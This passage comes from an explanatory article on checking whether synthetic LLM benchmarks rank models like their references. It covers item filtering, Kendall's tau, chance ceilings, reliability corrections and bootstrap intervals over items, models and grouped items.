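All the models answered at temperature 0, so each chose its most likely output at every step. Zheng and colleagues used one prompt for each question format. A program checked answers against the key where it could, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the rest. This limits how much the ranking depends on one model's grading.

The prompts also told models to answer without showing their reasoning. Some models benefit more than others from working through a problem, so this instruction could change their ranking. If the reference scores came from a leaderboard that allowed reasoning, tau would reflect differences in both prompts and items.

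The safest approach is to run both suites with the same model versions, prompts, settings and scoring rules. Taking reference scores from a public leaderboard takes less work, but it gives up this control and limits the panel to models on the leaderboard. Perlitz and colleagues had to leave out HELM, a collection of language model tests, because too few of its models appeared on the other benchmarks.

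### Filtering the items

Some generated items are faulty, and builders usually remove them before ranking the models. Zheng and colleagues dropped items that had formatting errors, that they could not score, or that a quality check flagged as ambiguous, badly posed or marked with the wrong answer. This left 14,893 of the 16,669 items, or 89%. They removed 3.5% of gpt-5-mini's items and 14.1% of Qwen3-Next's.

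The filter also changed the mix of questions, as the counts below show.

| Items | Generated | Kept | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, one answer | 10,324 | 9,708 | 6% |
| Multiple choice, several answers | 1,397 | 1,121 | 20% |
| Open-ended | 3,366 | 2,869 | 15% |
| Structured answer | 1,439 | 1,094 | 24% |
| Easiest level | 2,272 | 2,174 | 4% |
| Hardest level | 1,554 | 1,244 | 20% |
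| Standard | 12,620 | 11,597 | 8% |
| Adversarial | 4,038 | 3,289 | 19% |

The items left after filtering are easier, according to the generators' own labels, and a larger share are single-answer multiple choice. If strong models differ mainly on hard questions, the filter may have removed some of the items that separate them. But hard questions are also harder to write correctly, so many of the discarded items may have been flawed.

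Two people audited a sample of generated items, and at least one of them found a fatal flaw in 5 of the 146 items that both rated (3.4%). This is well below the 11% that the filter removed, but the audit is inconclusive because the sample was small and the filter also removed items for reasons other than fatal flaws.

Filtering becomes riskier when it uses the panel's own answers. In Zheng and colleagues' study, the quality judge received a few of these answers along with the question and the key. If several good models independently give the same answer and it differs from the key, the key is probably wrong. But sometimes the key is right and only one model answered correctly. Dropping the item then removes that model's advantage and shifts the ranking in favour of the models that gave the majority answer.

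A filter can also favour an expected order of models. *Benchmark^2*, as Zheng and colleagues describe it, flags upsets within a model family and uses its quality measures to select smaller suites. Suppose a builder applied a similar rule to the five items in the first table, on which the invented models A, B and C scored 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The rule would remove item 3 as an upset, because B solved it and the higher-scoring A did not. C also failed item 3, so on the other four items A scores 1.0 and B and C both score 0.5.

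A's lead over B has grown from 20 points to 50 without any new evidence, and B's lead over C has disappeared because item 3 was the only item that separated them. Resampling the four remaining items could never put B ahead of A, so the ranking would also look more certain than it should. If the expected order came from the reference ranking, the filter would build that ranking into the suite, and a high tau would show little about the items.

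The remedy is to select items with one set of models and compute tau on another. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses answers from Qwen3 models to choose 100-item subsets of six benchmarks. It then tests the subsets on Qwen2.5 models and on a cross-model group, and reports strong agreement with the full-benchmark rankings. Tests outside the original family matter because related models may share weaknesses. Bowyer and colleagues also measure rank agreement on models they did not use for fitting. Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, used the same panel to help filter the items and to produce the rankings.

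A filter that improves a suite in other ways may not improve its tau. *InfiX-V1* (2026) selected benchmarks from a pool of 44 candidates based on how often other reports used them, how stable their scores were, how well they separated models and how much they overlapped. The selection had a tau of 0.769 with the full pool, while random selections averaged 0.782, with an interval from 0.615 to 0.923. The filtered selection scored better than the random average on every other criterion.

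This result concerns whole benchmarks and uses the unfiltered pool's ranking as its reference, which random samples from the pool tend to reproduce. Removing items with wrong answer keys could still raise agreement with an outside reference. A benchmark builder can check this by reporting tau with that reference before and after filtering.

### Comparing the rankings

Zheng and colleagues found that tau "varies sharply by variant". The generators' suites ranked the models consistently in some variants and less consistently in others. They associate the less consistent rankings with ambiguous items and low *discrimination*, the correlation between success on an item and success on the rest of the suite. When discrimination is near zero, strong models do hardly better on an item than weak ones.

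Every variant except the English version of CSBench used the same six generators and ten answering models. A generator that preserves the ranking in one subject may not preserve it in another, so builders need to test each subject separately.

The size of the variation is less clear. Zheng and colleagues plot their tau values in a chart but quote none of them in the text. They describe bootstrap intervals over items as part of the method but don't report those in the text either, so readers can't tell from it how many of the differences between variants are larger than those a new draw of items would produce. They also call the comparison order a "reference/consensus ranking", so it is unclear whether tau measures agreement with the seed benchmarks or among the generated suites.

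The choice of coefficient can also change the conclusion. Across many pairs of benchmarks and sets of models, Perlitz and colleagues found that Pearson's correlation was about 0.2 higher than tau. Some researchers still apply the same cutoff to score and rank correlations, so two benchmarks can pass on one measure and fail on the other.

Perlitz and colleagues recommend comparing a new benchmark's agreement with the reference to that of other benchmarks, rather than to a fixed cutoff. The researcher computes the mean and standard deviation of the other benchmarks' agreement scores, then converts the new benchmark's score to a *z-score*, the number of standard deviations it falls above or below that mean. For example, if established benchmarks have an average tau of 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.10, a synthetic suite with a tau of 0.65 has a z-score of 0.5. The suite agrees with the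 reference better than a typical established benchmark does, even though its tau is far below the 0.9 cutoff.

This comparison is fairer than a fixed cutoff, as long as every benchmark is compared on similar models with the same coefficient. But a mediocre suite can pass if the existing benchmarks agree poorly with the reference. A benchmark that belongs to an aggregate reference also has inflated agreement because it is partly compared with itself, as is a suite that belongs to a consensus. To compare such a benchmark fairly with a new suite, researchers should leave it out of the aggregate when computing its score.

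Perlitz and colleagues also warn against reading too much into high or low agreement between two benchmarks. Agreement may be high only because strong models are good at many tasks, even if the benchmarks measure different abilities. It may be low because the new suite measures the wrong thing, or because its ranking is too unstable to agree with any other. The usual remedy for an unstable ranking is to add items.

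## How much would two rankings disagree by chance alone?

Two suites that measure exactly the same thing would still order some models differently, because each contains a different sample of items. The *chance ceiling* is the average tau between two such suites. We can't expect a synthetic benchmark to exceed this ceiling, even if its items are as good as the reference's. A tau of 0.70 is disappointing when the chance ceiling is 0.95, but about as good as possible when the ceiling is 0.72.

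The ceiling is an average, so a pair of suites can exceed it by chance. The ceiling depends on how many items each suite has, how far apart the models are, and how often they succeed on different items.

### One pair of models

Let D be the true gap between two models, meaning the difference between their average scores over the whole pool of possible items. On single items the difference varies around D, with a standard deviation that we can call v. If we draw N items at random, the average difference over those items has mean D and standard deviation v/√N, and its distribution is roughly normal unless N is small. The better model ranks higher whenever this average is above zero, which happens with probability

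p = Φ(D√N / v),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Suppose two models are 2 points apart and have different outcomes on 15% of items. The better model alone solves 8.5% of the items, and the weaker one alone solves 6.5%. The score difference is 1 or −1 on 15% of items and 0 on the rest, so its standard deviation v is √(0.15 − 0.02²), or 0.387. With 300 items, the standard deviation of the average difference is 0.387/√300, or 2.2 percentage points, which is slightly more than the gap. The probability of the right order is Φ(0.90), or 0.81, so the weaker model would score higher on nearly one suite in five.

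In a tau between the suite and the true order, the pair counts as +1 if the suite orders it correctly and −1 if not, so it adds 2p − 1, or 0.63, on average. In a tau between two independent suites of 300 items each, the pair counts as +1 if both suites are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.81² + 0.19², or about 0.70. The suites disagree the other 30% of the time, so the pair adds only (2p − 1)², or 0.40, on average.

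The table below repeats the calculation for other gaps, again with 300 items and different outcomes on 15% of them.

| True gap | Probability of right order | Added to tau with the true order | Added to tau between two suites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 2 points | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 4 points | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 6 points | 0.997 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Experiments with real benchmarks give similar figures. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) measured how often small subsets of large benchmarks ordered two models as the full benchmark did. For models about 2 points apart, subsets of 250 randomly chosen items agreed with the full benchmark at least 80% of the time. The formula gives 79% for 250 items if the models differ on 15% of them. With only 10 items from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, no method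 of choosing the items ordered models 2 points apart correctly more than 65% of the time.

### From one pair to a panel

Tau is an average over pairs, so the expected tau for a panel is the average of these contributions:

expected tau with the true order = average of (2p − 1)

chance ceiling for two equal suites = average of (2p − 1)²

If the suites have different sizes, each pair has a separate p for each suite, and we multiply the two values of 2p − 1 instead of squaring one. In the example above, a reference with 3,000 items would order the pair correctly 99.8% of the time. The pair would then add about 0.63 to tau between the reference and the 300-item suite, almost as much as if we knew the true order.

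An appendix to *STRABLE* (2026) derives these formulas. STRABLE is a benchmark of 108 real-world data tables that contain text as well as numbers, and its creators used it to compare 445 machine-learning pipelines. The sampled unit is a whole table, but the mathematics is the same for items. The derivation begins with three assumptions:

- The tables are independent draws from one population.
- A model's score on a table is its average score plus a random deviation.
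- The deviations are independent and normal, with the same variance for every model and table.

The third assumption is unrealistic because some models are better suited to certain kinds of table, so the appendix then lets v differ between pairs of models. v is small when two models have similar strengths, because they tend to do well and badly on the same tables. It is large when their strengths differ, which can make them hard to order even when one is much better on average. In the appendix's example, a rival 0.20 behind the best model is harder to rank reliably than one 0.05 behind, because its results relative to the best model vary five times as much.

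The assumption of independent draws matters more for synthetic benchmarks. If a generator writes six questions about one passage, a model that misunderstands the passage may miss all six. The suite then contains less information than the same number of independent items would, so the real ceiling is lower than the formula gives.

*STRABLE* also relates disagreement with the true order to disagreement between two suites. If e = 2p − 1, a pair's shortfall from perfect agreement is 1 − e against the true order and 1 − e² between two suites. Since 1 − e² = (1 − e)(1 + e), the second shortfall is 1 + e times the first. This factor is close to 2 for well-separated models and close to 1 for near ties.

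As suites grow very large, the factor for the whole panel approaches 2, because each suite adds its own rare errors and the two almost never share one. At realistic sizes, most disagreements come from near ties, and the factor is smaller. If gaps between models are equally common at every size relative to their noise, the factor is √2 (about 1.41), which matches the value measured on STRABLE's results.

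In the earlier example of six models, tau was 0.73. Suppose both suites had 300 items, the reference scores were the true scores, and v was 0.5 for every pair, so outcomes differed on about a quarter of the items. The expected tau with the true order is then 0.93, and the chance ceiling is 0.90. These fall short of 1 by 0.067 and 0.096, a ratio of 1.44. Chance would reverse 0.7 of the 15 pairs on average, compared with two reversals in the example.

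The reversal of D and E is more surprising than the reversal of B and C. By chance alone, two suites of this size would rank B and C, which were one point apart, in opposite orders 46% of the time, but would do so for D and E, which were eight points apart, less than 1% of the time. The reference score is uncertain, but even if the true gap between D and E were only four points, the suites would reverse them only 15% of the time. A builder investigating the low tau should therefore look at how D and E did on particular items and ignore B and C.

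The ceiling depends on the panel just as tau does. Yauney and colleagues used the same method to choose 10 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, and 10 from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Both subsets could reliably order models at least 6 points apart. Yet tau with the full benchmark was 0.73 for the BIG-Bench Hard subset and 0.43 for the GPQA subset. Scores ranged from 25 to 75 on BIG-Bench Hard but only from 21 to 45 on GPQA, so more pairs of models were too close to separate on GPQA.

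Adding items quickly settles the order of models whose scores are far apart, and after that nearly all the remaining disagreement comes from the closest pairs. *STRABLE*'s bounds imply that two suites need fewer tables to agree on the best model than on the whole ranking, unless the hardest pair to separate includes the best model.

### A suite of 275 items

If models score about 87% on a suite of 275 items, the standard error of one score is √(0.87 × 0.13 / 275), or 2.0 percentage points.

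To calculate the ceiling, we need the standard error of the difference between two scores. If the models' errors were unrelated, it would be √2 times the standard error of a single score, or 2.9 points. But models tend to fail on the same hard questions, and these shared failures cancel out when we subtract one score from the other. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the standard error of the difference is about the same as that of a single score. Here that is 2 points, which corresponds to the two models having different outcomes on roughly 11% of the items.

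A 2-point lead on this suite is then one standard error. If the true gap is 2 points, the better model ranks higher with probability 0.84, and the pair's expected contribution to tau between two such suites is 0.47, before averaging over all pairs. The next table gives the expected tau for ten models whose true scores are evenly spaced around 87%, assuming a standard error of 2 points for every difference.

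| Space between neighbours | Range from worst to best | Tau with the true order | Chance ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 4.5 points | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| 1 point | 9 points | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| 2 points | 18 points | 0.93 | 0.88 |

When neighbouring models are one point apart, two equally good suites would disagree on about 7 of the 45 pairs. A builder who required a tau of at least 0.9 would usually reject a perfect replica of the reference. A tau of 0.65 would be about as high as anyone could expect on this panel, but it would suggest a problem on the panel with two-point spacing.

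Both suites would need 1,100 items, four times as many, to raise the ceiling for one-point spacing from 0.68 to 0.88.

Asking the same questions repeatedly may be cheaper than writing new ones. Wang found that the noise from models varying their answers to the same question is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was usually less than half the standard error from varying answers. If it were exactly half on our 275-item suite, averaging many answers per question would cut the standard error of a difference from 2 points to 0.9. The ceiling for one-point spacing would then be about 0.90, without new items. Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't have the same effect, because the model then repeats one answer that may be right or wrong by luck. We still wouldn't know how often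 it would be right if its answers varied.

### Estimating the ceiling from data

The formula requires the true gaps, which are unknown, so one solution is to use the observed gaps and standard deviations. Urbano and Marrero (2016), in *Toward Estimating the Rank Correlation between the Test Collection Results*, tested several ways of doing this for search engines. They simulated 30,000 test collections with known true system rankings and compared the estimated tau with the actual one. The typical error was about 0.065 with 10 queries and 0.035 with 50.

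The estimates tended to be too high, especially for small collections. This is expected, because noise usually creates some gap between the scores of even two equally good models, and the formula treats part of that gap as real.

The other common approach is a *split-half* check. The researcher splits a suite's items randomly in half, ranks the models on each half and computes tau between the two rankings, then averages tau over many random splits. The halves come from the same source and share no items, so they differ only by chance. However, this average is the ceiling for suites half as long, so the researcher has to extrapolate to the full length.

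*STRABLE* did this with its 108 tables. The average tau between disjoint sets of 54 tables was about 0.86, so the sets disagreed on 7% of pairs. Fitting a curve based on the theory to sets of up to 54 tables and extending it to 108 gave a tau of about 0.90 between two full-sized benchmarks. Dividing the 0.10 shortfall from 1 by 1.41 gives 0.07, so one full-sized benchmark's expected tau with the true order is 0.93. The factor can be anywhere from 1 to 2, which puts the expected tau between 0.90 and 0.95.

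The extrapolation is the weak step. Urbano and Marrero fitted a simple exponential curve to extrapolate from split halves. In their simulations, the resulting estimates were clearly worse than estimates from the pairwise gaps, and one version was about 0.055 too high regardless of the number of queries. *STRABLE*'s curve has a better theoretical basis but still relies on the assumptions above.

For a synthetic benchmark, it's useful to split both the synthetic suite and the reference suite in half. If the reference halves agree well on the ranking but the synthetic halves don't, the synthetic suite needs more items or better ones. Good agreement between halves doesn't show that the items are sound, because if a generator consistently writes questions that favour one model, both halves will favour it.

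Some researchers compare the ranking on a subset of items with the ranking on the full set, which gives much higher values. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* reports an average tau of 0.89 between the top-ten ranking on half its items and the ranking on all of them, rising to 0.93 with 70% of the items and 0.97 with 90%. These numbers are hard to interpret because the subset helps to determine the full ranking. If ten models were equally good and their order was pure noise, the expected tau between half the items and the full set would still be 0.50, compared with zero between two disjoint halves. With 90% of the items, the expected tau with the full set would be 0.80.

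Comparing a part with the whole can still be useful if the baseline has the same overlap. *STRABLE* tests whether pipelines rank differently in particular fields, such as health or education. For each of eight fields, it computes tau between the ranking on that field's tables and the ranking on all 108. It then does the same for 200 random subsets with the same number of tables as that field. The middle 95% of these values is the range expected from chance alone.

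Food was the only field to fall below its band, with a tau of 0.27 over six tables. Education, with ten tables, was borderline at 0.54. Without the band, a reader couldn't tell whether 0.27 was unusual, because rankings based on six tables are unstable anyway. But with eight fields, the chance that at least one falls below its band by luck is up to about 18%, if the fields are independent and each band leaves out 2.5% at the bottom. *STRABLE* attributes the result to the varied vocabulary of food reviews, which is plausible but would be more convincing with more than six tables.

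The same method works for a synthetic benchmark when the reference benchmark is large. To judge a synthetic suite of 200 items, a researcher can draw many sets of 200 items from the reference, compute tau between each set and the reference items left out of it, and check whether the synthetic suite's tau with those same left-out items falls within the range of these values.

In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) make a similar comparison with three versions of tau. Their tool finds existing benchmark items that match a described use, such as estimating calories from a description of a meal. They tested whether eight models ranked the same way on the retrieved items as on an established test for that use, which they call the gold set. The retrieved sets were often small, so they averaged each of the following quantities over 50 random draws.

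| Quantity | One ranking comes from | The other comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved tau | The retrieved items | As many items from the gold set |
| Gold tau | The full gold set | A subset as large as the retrieved set |
| Repeatability tau | One subset of the gold set | Another subset of the same size |

Diddee and colleagues subtract retrieved tau from gold tau and treat a large difference as evidence that the retrieved items rank models differently for reasons other than chance. But retrieved tau would be lower than gold tau even if the retrieved items were perfect, because gold tau compares a small set with the full set, while retrieved tau compares two small sets. In the pair from the start of this section, the same suite adds 0.63 in one kind of comparison and 0.40 in the other.

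Repeatability tau is the fairer ceiling, since both of its rankings come from small sets. Diddee and colleagues report it as a check and find it fairly close to gold tau for most uses. Retrieved tau was often much lower than both, and sometimes near zero or negative, so chance doesn't explain those cases. Diddee and colleagues attribute these gaps to differences in format, scoring and the skill the items test.

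According to the appendix, the procedure draws gold items separately for each model, which affects all three quantities. When models answer different questions, their shared failures no longer cancel out in the comparison, so the gap between any two models is noisier and the ceiling is lower. Researchers who want the ceiling for ordinary benchmarks should give every model the same items in each draw.

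In some fields, sibling benchmarks already exist. *GenTREC* (2025) compares a search-engine collection written by a language model with five collections from TREC, a series of search evaluations. The five TREC collections differ only in their queries, so the taus between them show how much changing the queries affects the ranking. This is a fair but demanding standard for the generated collection, because its documents and relevance labels differ too.

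All of these estimates treat the answer key as fixed, which may be too generous an assumption when a language model wrote it. *Overview of EIREX 2010* (2012) measured the effect of changing only the key in a search evaluation by ranking the same systems on the same queries with 5,000 random pairs of judgment sets. Average tau was 0.93 for two measures that consider the top 100 results, but 0.74 for one that depends only on the position of the first relevant result. A generated suite can lose agreement through variation in its answer key as well as through the sampling of items.

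### Correcting tau for unreliability

Instead of comparing an observed correlation with its ceiling, researchers sometimes try to remove the effect of noise altogether. The method dates back to the psychologist Charles Spearman in 1904. A test's *reliability* is the correlation between two equally long versions of it. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), which studies how irrelevant text changes models' answers, gives the formula for two noisy measurements:

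observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability 1 × reliability 2).

Dividing the observed correlation between two suites by the square root of the product of their reliabilities gives an estimate of the true correlation. If both suites have a reliability of 0.80 and the observed correlation is 0.60, the estimate is 0.75.

A split-half check gives the reliability of half a test. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), converts the split-half correlation r to the reliability of the full test, so a correlation of 0.60 becomes a reliability of 0.75.

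Both formulas are for Pearson correlations. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) notes that they are only approximate for rank correlations, and with tau the error can be substantial. In *STRABLE*, the Spearman–Brown formula would raise the split-half tau of 0.86 to 0.92 at full length, while *STRABLE*'s own curve gives 0.90. Taking the square root would then give a tau of 0.96 with the true order instead of 0.93, which lowers the estimated share of discordant pairs from 3.5% to about 2%.

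Under the model used here, the square root of the ceiling always overestimates the expected tau with the true order. Tau between two equal suites is the average of (2p − 1)², and the square root of that average is never smaller than the average of 2p − 1, which is the expected tau with the true order. For the ten models spaced one point apart, the square root of the ceiling is 0.82, but the expected tau with the true order is only 0.79.

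Even for ordinary correlations, the correction can mislead when the reliabilities are wrong. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) corrects a Spearman correlation from all its data using reliabilities from only half the data. Suppose the observed correlation and both half-data reliabilities are 0.60. Dividing by the half-data reliability gives 1.0, while dividing by the full-data value of 0.75 gives 0.80. The paper warns that its corrected figure is a diagnostic, not a calibrated estimate.

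Low reliability makes the correction unstable. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares language models' ratings of AI at work with human ratings. The split-half correlation of the human averages by occupation was only 0.049, which implies a maximum correlation of about 0.30 with an error-free score. But the reported interval for the split-half correlation is 0.010 to 0.087, so the maximum could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.40. An observed correlation of 0.12 would be corrected to 0.86 using the lowest maximum and to 0.30 using the highest.

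Corrected values can exceed 1, which is impossible for a true correlation. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) caps such values at 1, which hides how poor the estimates were. It also finds that its results are sensitive to the reliability of short questionnaires.

However, an observed correlation can legitimately exceed the split-half correlation. In the survey study, a language model's predictions of differences by ideology correlated at 0.47 with half of the respondents, while the two halves of the respondents correlated at only 0.35 with each other. The predictions contained no sampling noise, so only one side of the first comparison was noisy. For the same reason, a small synthetic suite can agree better with a very large reference than its own halves agree with each other.

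The formulas assume that the two suites' errors are independent, so a tau well above the correct ceiling may mean that the errors are correlated. If a generator has produced near-copies of the reference items, a model that does well on an original by luck will probably do well on its copy too. The synthetic ranking will then reproduce the reference ranking's chance errors along with the real differences between models. Correcting such a tau for unreliability would only raise it further.

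## How is a bootstrap interval over items computed, and what does it cover?

Resampling a suite's items shows how much tau depends on the particular items in it. The standard method is the *bootstrap*, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979.

### The procedure

The starting point is the synthetic suite's table of results, in which each of the N columns is an item.

1. Draw N columns at random, putting each one back before the next draw.
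2. Average each model's results over the drawn columns.
3. Rank the models by these averages and compute tau with the reference ranking.
4. Repeat the first three steps many times and keep every tau.
5. Sort the taus. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% interval.

Each pass through the first three steps produces one *replicate*. A replicate contains about 63% of the original items, some of them more than once. A program can give repeated items more weight instead of copying their columns. *RankShift* (Afolabi and Lee, 2026), a study of software that turns pictures of document pages into text, counts how often each page is drawn and uses the counts as weights in the averages.

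The interval comes from 2,000 bootstrap replicates, with 50 taus beyond each end. More replicates would make the ends more precise but wouldn't narrow the interval, because the number of items would stay the same.

The first step draws whole columns, so every model keeps its result on each drawn item, and the failures that models share cancel out when models are compared. Wang gives figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two models that each solve about half the problems, the standard error of the gap between their scores is about 6 percentage points if they answer separate draws of problems and about 4 points if they answer the same draw. Drawing items separately for each model would therefore change the rankings more than a real new suite would.

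Models often tie exactly in the bootstrap replicates because scores on 300 items change in steps of a third of a percentage point. Tau-b adjusts for ties, so it is the safer version to compute.

### A worked example

In the six-model example, the synthetic suite puts C one point ahead of B and E one point ahead of D, while the reference reverses both pairs, so tau is 0.73. Suppose the suite has 300 items and any two models among A to E have different outcomes on 15% of them. C's one-point lead over B then comes from 45 items, of which C alone solved 24 and B alone solved 21.

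Each replicate contains a different mix of those 45 items, so the gap between B and C varies, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. B therefore overtakes C in about a third of replicates, and the pair is concordant in those replicates. The table below gives the same calculation for all 15 pairs, with the reference ranking fixed and a tie counted as half.

| Pairs | Gap on the synthetic suite | Concordant in the original suite? | Concordant in replicates |
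|---|---|---|---|
| B and C; D and E | 1 point | No | 33% |
| A and C | 2 points | Yes | 81% |
| A and B; B and E | 3 points | Yes | 91% |
| B and D; C and E | 4 points | Yes | 96% |
| C and D | 5 points | Yes | 99% |
| The other seven pairs | 6 points or more | Yes | Over 99% |

The mean tau over the replicates is about 0.76, slightly above the observed 0.73, because a change in either of the two discordant pairs can only raise tau, and these pairs change often since the models in each have such close scores. The ends of the interval fall on one of the few values tau can take for six models, or between them when there are ties.

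### Drawing from one suite or from both

Keeping the reference fixed treats its ranking as exact. The interval then describes how well other suites of this kind would reproduce that ranking. Fixing the reference is reasonable if it has many thousands of items, or if the builder only wants to match one published leaderboard.

But many reference benchmarks are samples of a few hundred questions. Each replicate should then also resample the reference items and recompute the reference ranking. The two draws are independent because the suites have different items.

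Suppose the reference in the example also has 300 items and its gaps have a standard deviation of 2.9 points. B leads C by only one point on the reference, so their order reverses in 36% of draws, and the pair is now concordant in 45% of replicates instead of 33%. D and E are still concordant in 33%, because D's eight-point lead on the reference almost never disappears. Mean tau is still 0.76, but the individual taus vary more because more pairs can switch between concordant and discordant.

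Noise in just one of the two rankings can widen the bootstrap interval for tau. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) compared a ranking of summarization systems from human judgments with one from an automatic score such as ROUGE, which counts words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written one. People had judged summaries of only 100 articles. Earlier studies computed the automatic scores on the same 100, but Deutsch and colleagues computed them on all 11,490 articles in the test set. This made the intervals 51% narrower on average on the SummEval dataset and 16% narrower on REALSumm.

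Those intervals narrowed because the automatic ranking used over a hundred times as many articles. A researcher who leaves a small reference out of the resampling also gets a narrower interval, but has no new data to justify it.

Some pairs of suites share their underlying items. Afolabi and Lee compare rankings on 1,355 digital pages with rankings on scans of the same pages, and they apply each bootstrap draw to both versions. When they compare different types of page, such as newspapers and textbooks, they draw from each type separately. If a synthetic benchmark rewrites questions from the reference suite, each rewritten question should be drawn together with its original.

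### Drawing models as well as items

Every interval so far keeps the panel of models fixed. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) sets out three resampling options, which in benchmark terms are as follows.

| The researcher draws | And keeps fixed | The interval applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Items | The models | The same models on new items |
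| Models | The items | New models on the same items |
| Items and models | Nothing | New models on new items |

The program draws models the same way it draws items, except that it picks rows of the table. With a panel of six, each replicate contains about four different models, and the rest are copies. Each copy ties with its original on both suites, which would lower the average plain tau in the example from 0.73 to 0.61 even though the suites disagree no more than before. Tau-b avoids this drop by adjusting for ties.

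Deutsch and colleagues tested the three options on real data. They split the systems and the articles at random into two halves, computed a 95% interval from one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other half. They repeated this 1,000 times for each of three datasets. The table shows how often the interval contained that correlation.

| Drawn in each replicate | TAC 2008 (58 systems) | SummEval (16 systems) | REALSumm (25 systems) |
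|---|---|---|---|
| Articles only | 58% | 70% | 68% |
| Systems only | 76% | 81% | 80% |
| Both | 82% | 98% | 94% |

Their 95% target is too strict. A 95% interval should contain the true correlation 95% of the time, but they check it against the other half of the data, which gives only a second noisy estimate of that correlation. If the two halves are equally noisy and the errors are roughly normal, a correct interval contains the second estimate about 83% of the time. Resampling only systems gives coverage fairly close to 83%, and resampling both systems and articles may give intervals that are too wide on two of the datasets. Resampling only articles gives coverage well below 83% on all three.

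The simulation used Pearson's coefficient and a single automatic score, so the exact percentages may not hold for tau or for language model benchmarks. It does show that an interval over items can be much too narrow for predicting how a benchmark will rank other models.

When Deutsch and colleagues resampled both systems and items, the intervals for tau were wide. For one version of ROUGE on SummEval, the interval ran from -0.09 to 0.84, which they say means the score could be misordering anywhere from 9% to 54% of system pairs.

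Afolabi and Lee resampled both items (here, pages) and models, so the two kinds of interval can be compared directly. Tau between the rankings of 16 models on digital and scanned pages was 0.80. When they resampled pages, the interval for the share of reversed pairs was 6.7% to 13.3%, which corresponds to a tau of about 0.73 to 0.87. When they resampled models, the interval for tau was 0.59 to 0.95, nearly three times as wide.

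Adding items does little to reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of models. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026) ranked 14 models on several reasoning benchmarks, including CogniLoad, a suite of program-generated logic puzzles, and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems written by people. Spearman's rho between the accuracy rankings on these two was 0.59, and resampling the models gave an interval of 0.04 to 0.93. Each benchmark already had more than 1,300 items, so narrowing the interval noticeably would have required more models.

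The interval also depends on how closely the two rankings agree across the panel. When Kaiser and colleagues ranked the same models by correct answers per thousand output tokens, rho between CogniLoad and GSM8K was 0.88, with an interval of 0.72 to 0.98.

Resampling models also has a weakness, because panels are rarely random samples of models. Kaiser and colleagues' panel includes several models from the same families, which are likely to share strengths and weaknesses. Treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow for a claim about models in general. If a buyer is choosing among exactly these models, there is no reason to resample models, and the interval over items is the relevant one.

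### Items that come in groups

Items from the same document, template or topic aren't independent draws, so the remedy is to draw whole groups. If a generator wrote six questions about each passage, the program draws passages and keeps all six questions from each one it picks.

*Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström, 2024) gives the example of a speech test with several recordings from each speaker, where ignoring which recordings share a speaker makes the intervals too narrow. *TerraBench* (2026), a test of software agents that work with data about the Earth, applies the same principle within items. An agent takes many steps and fills in several output fields for each item, but the bootstrap draws whole items and doesn't count the steps or fields as separate evidence.

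*What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of grouping on Lit2Test, a benchmark in which four models propose experiments based on each of 200 groups of four related research papers. A judge model compares every pair of proposals within a group, which makes six comparisons per group and 1,200 in total. The six aren't independent, because they concern the same papers and each proposal appears in three comparisons.

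When the researchers resampled groups of papers instead of single comparisons, the intervals became 11% to 27% wider. The 1,200 comparisons therefore gave about as much precision as 740 to 970 independent ones. These intervals are for Bradley–Terry quality scores, not tau. The four models were far enough apart that their ranking was the same in all 10,000 replicates with either method.

The effect on tau is larger when models are close. Suppose a suite has m items per group, and the difference between two models' results has a correlation of ρ between items in the same group. The variance of the gap between their scores is then

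(1 + (m − 1)ρ) times as large as with independent items.

If the 300 items in the example came from 50 passages with six questions each, and ρ were 0.2, the variance of a gap would double, as if the suite had only 150 independent items. The standard deviation of a gap would rise from 2.2 to 3.2 points, and C would overtake A in 26% of replicates instead of 19%. The increase comes from passages that suit some models better than others, because the difficulty of a passage that is equally hard for every model cancels out in the comparison.

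Templates can produce very large groups of related items. GSM-Symbolic, for example, has 5,000 items, made from 50 versions of each of 100 problems. Resampling the 5,000 items individually would give an interval that is far too narrow for a claim about other arithmetic problems, though suitable for a claim about new names and numbers in the same 100 templates.

Whether the program should draw topics depends on how the builder chose them. If the builder picked 40 topics from a much longer list, another suite would have other topics, so the program should draw topics. If the subject has five fixed parts that every suite must cover, the parts aren't a sample, so the program should draw items within each part to keep the intended mix in every replicate. The same applies to Zheng and colleagues' quotas for question formats and difficulty levels.

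Resampling whole groups works poorly when there are only a few of them. A suite built from eight textbooks has eight groups, so its intervals are rough and usually too narrow. A builder with room for 300 questions therefore learns more from 100 passages with three questions each than from ten passages with thirty each. The builder also has to record which passage or template each item came from, because resampling by group requires it.

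### What an interval over items leaves out

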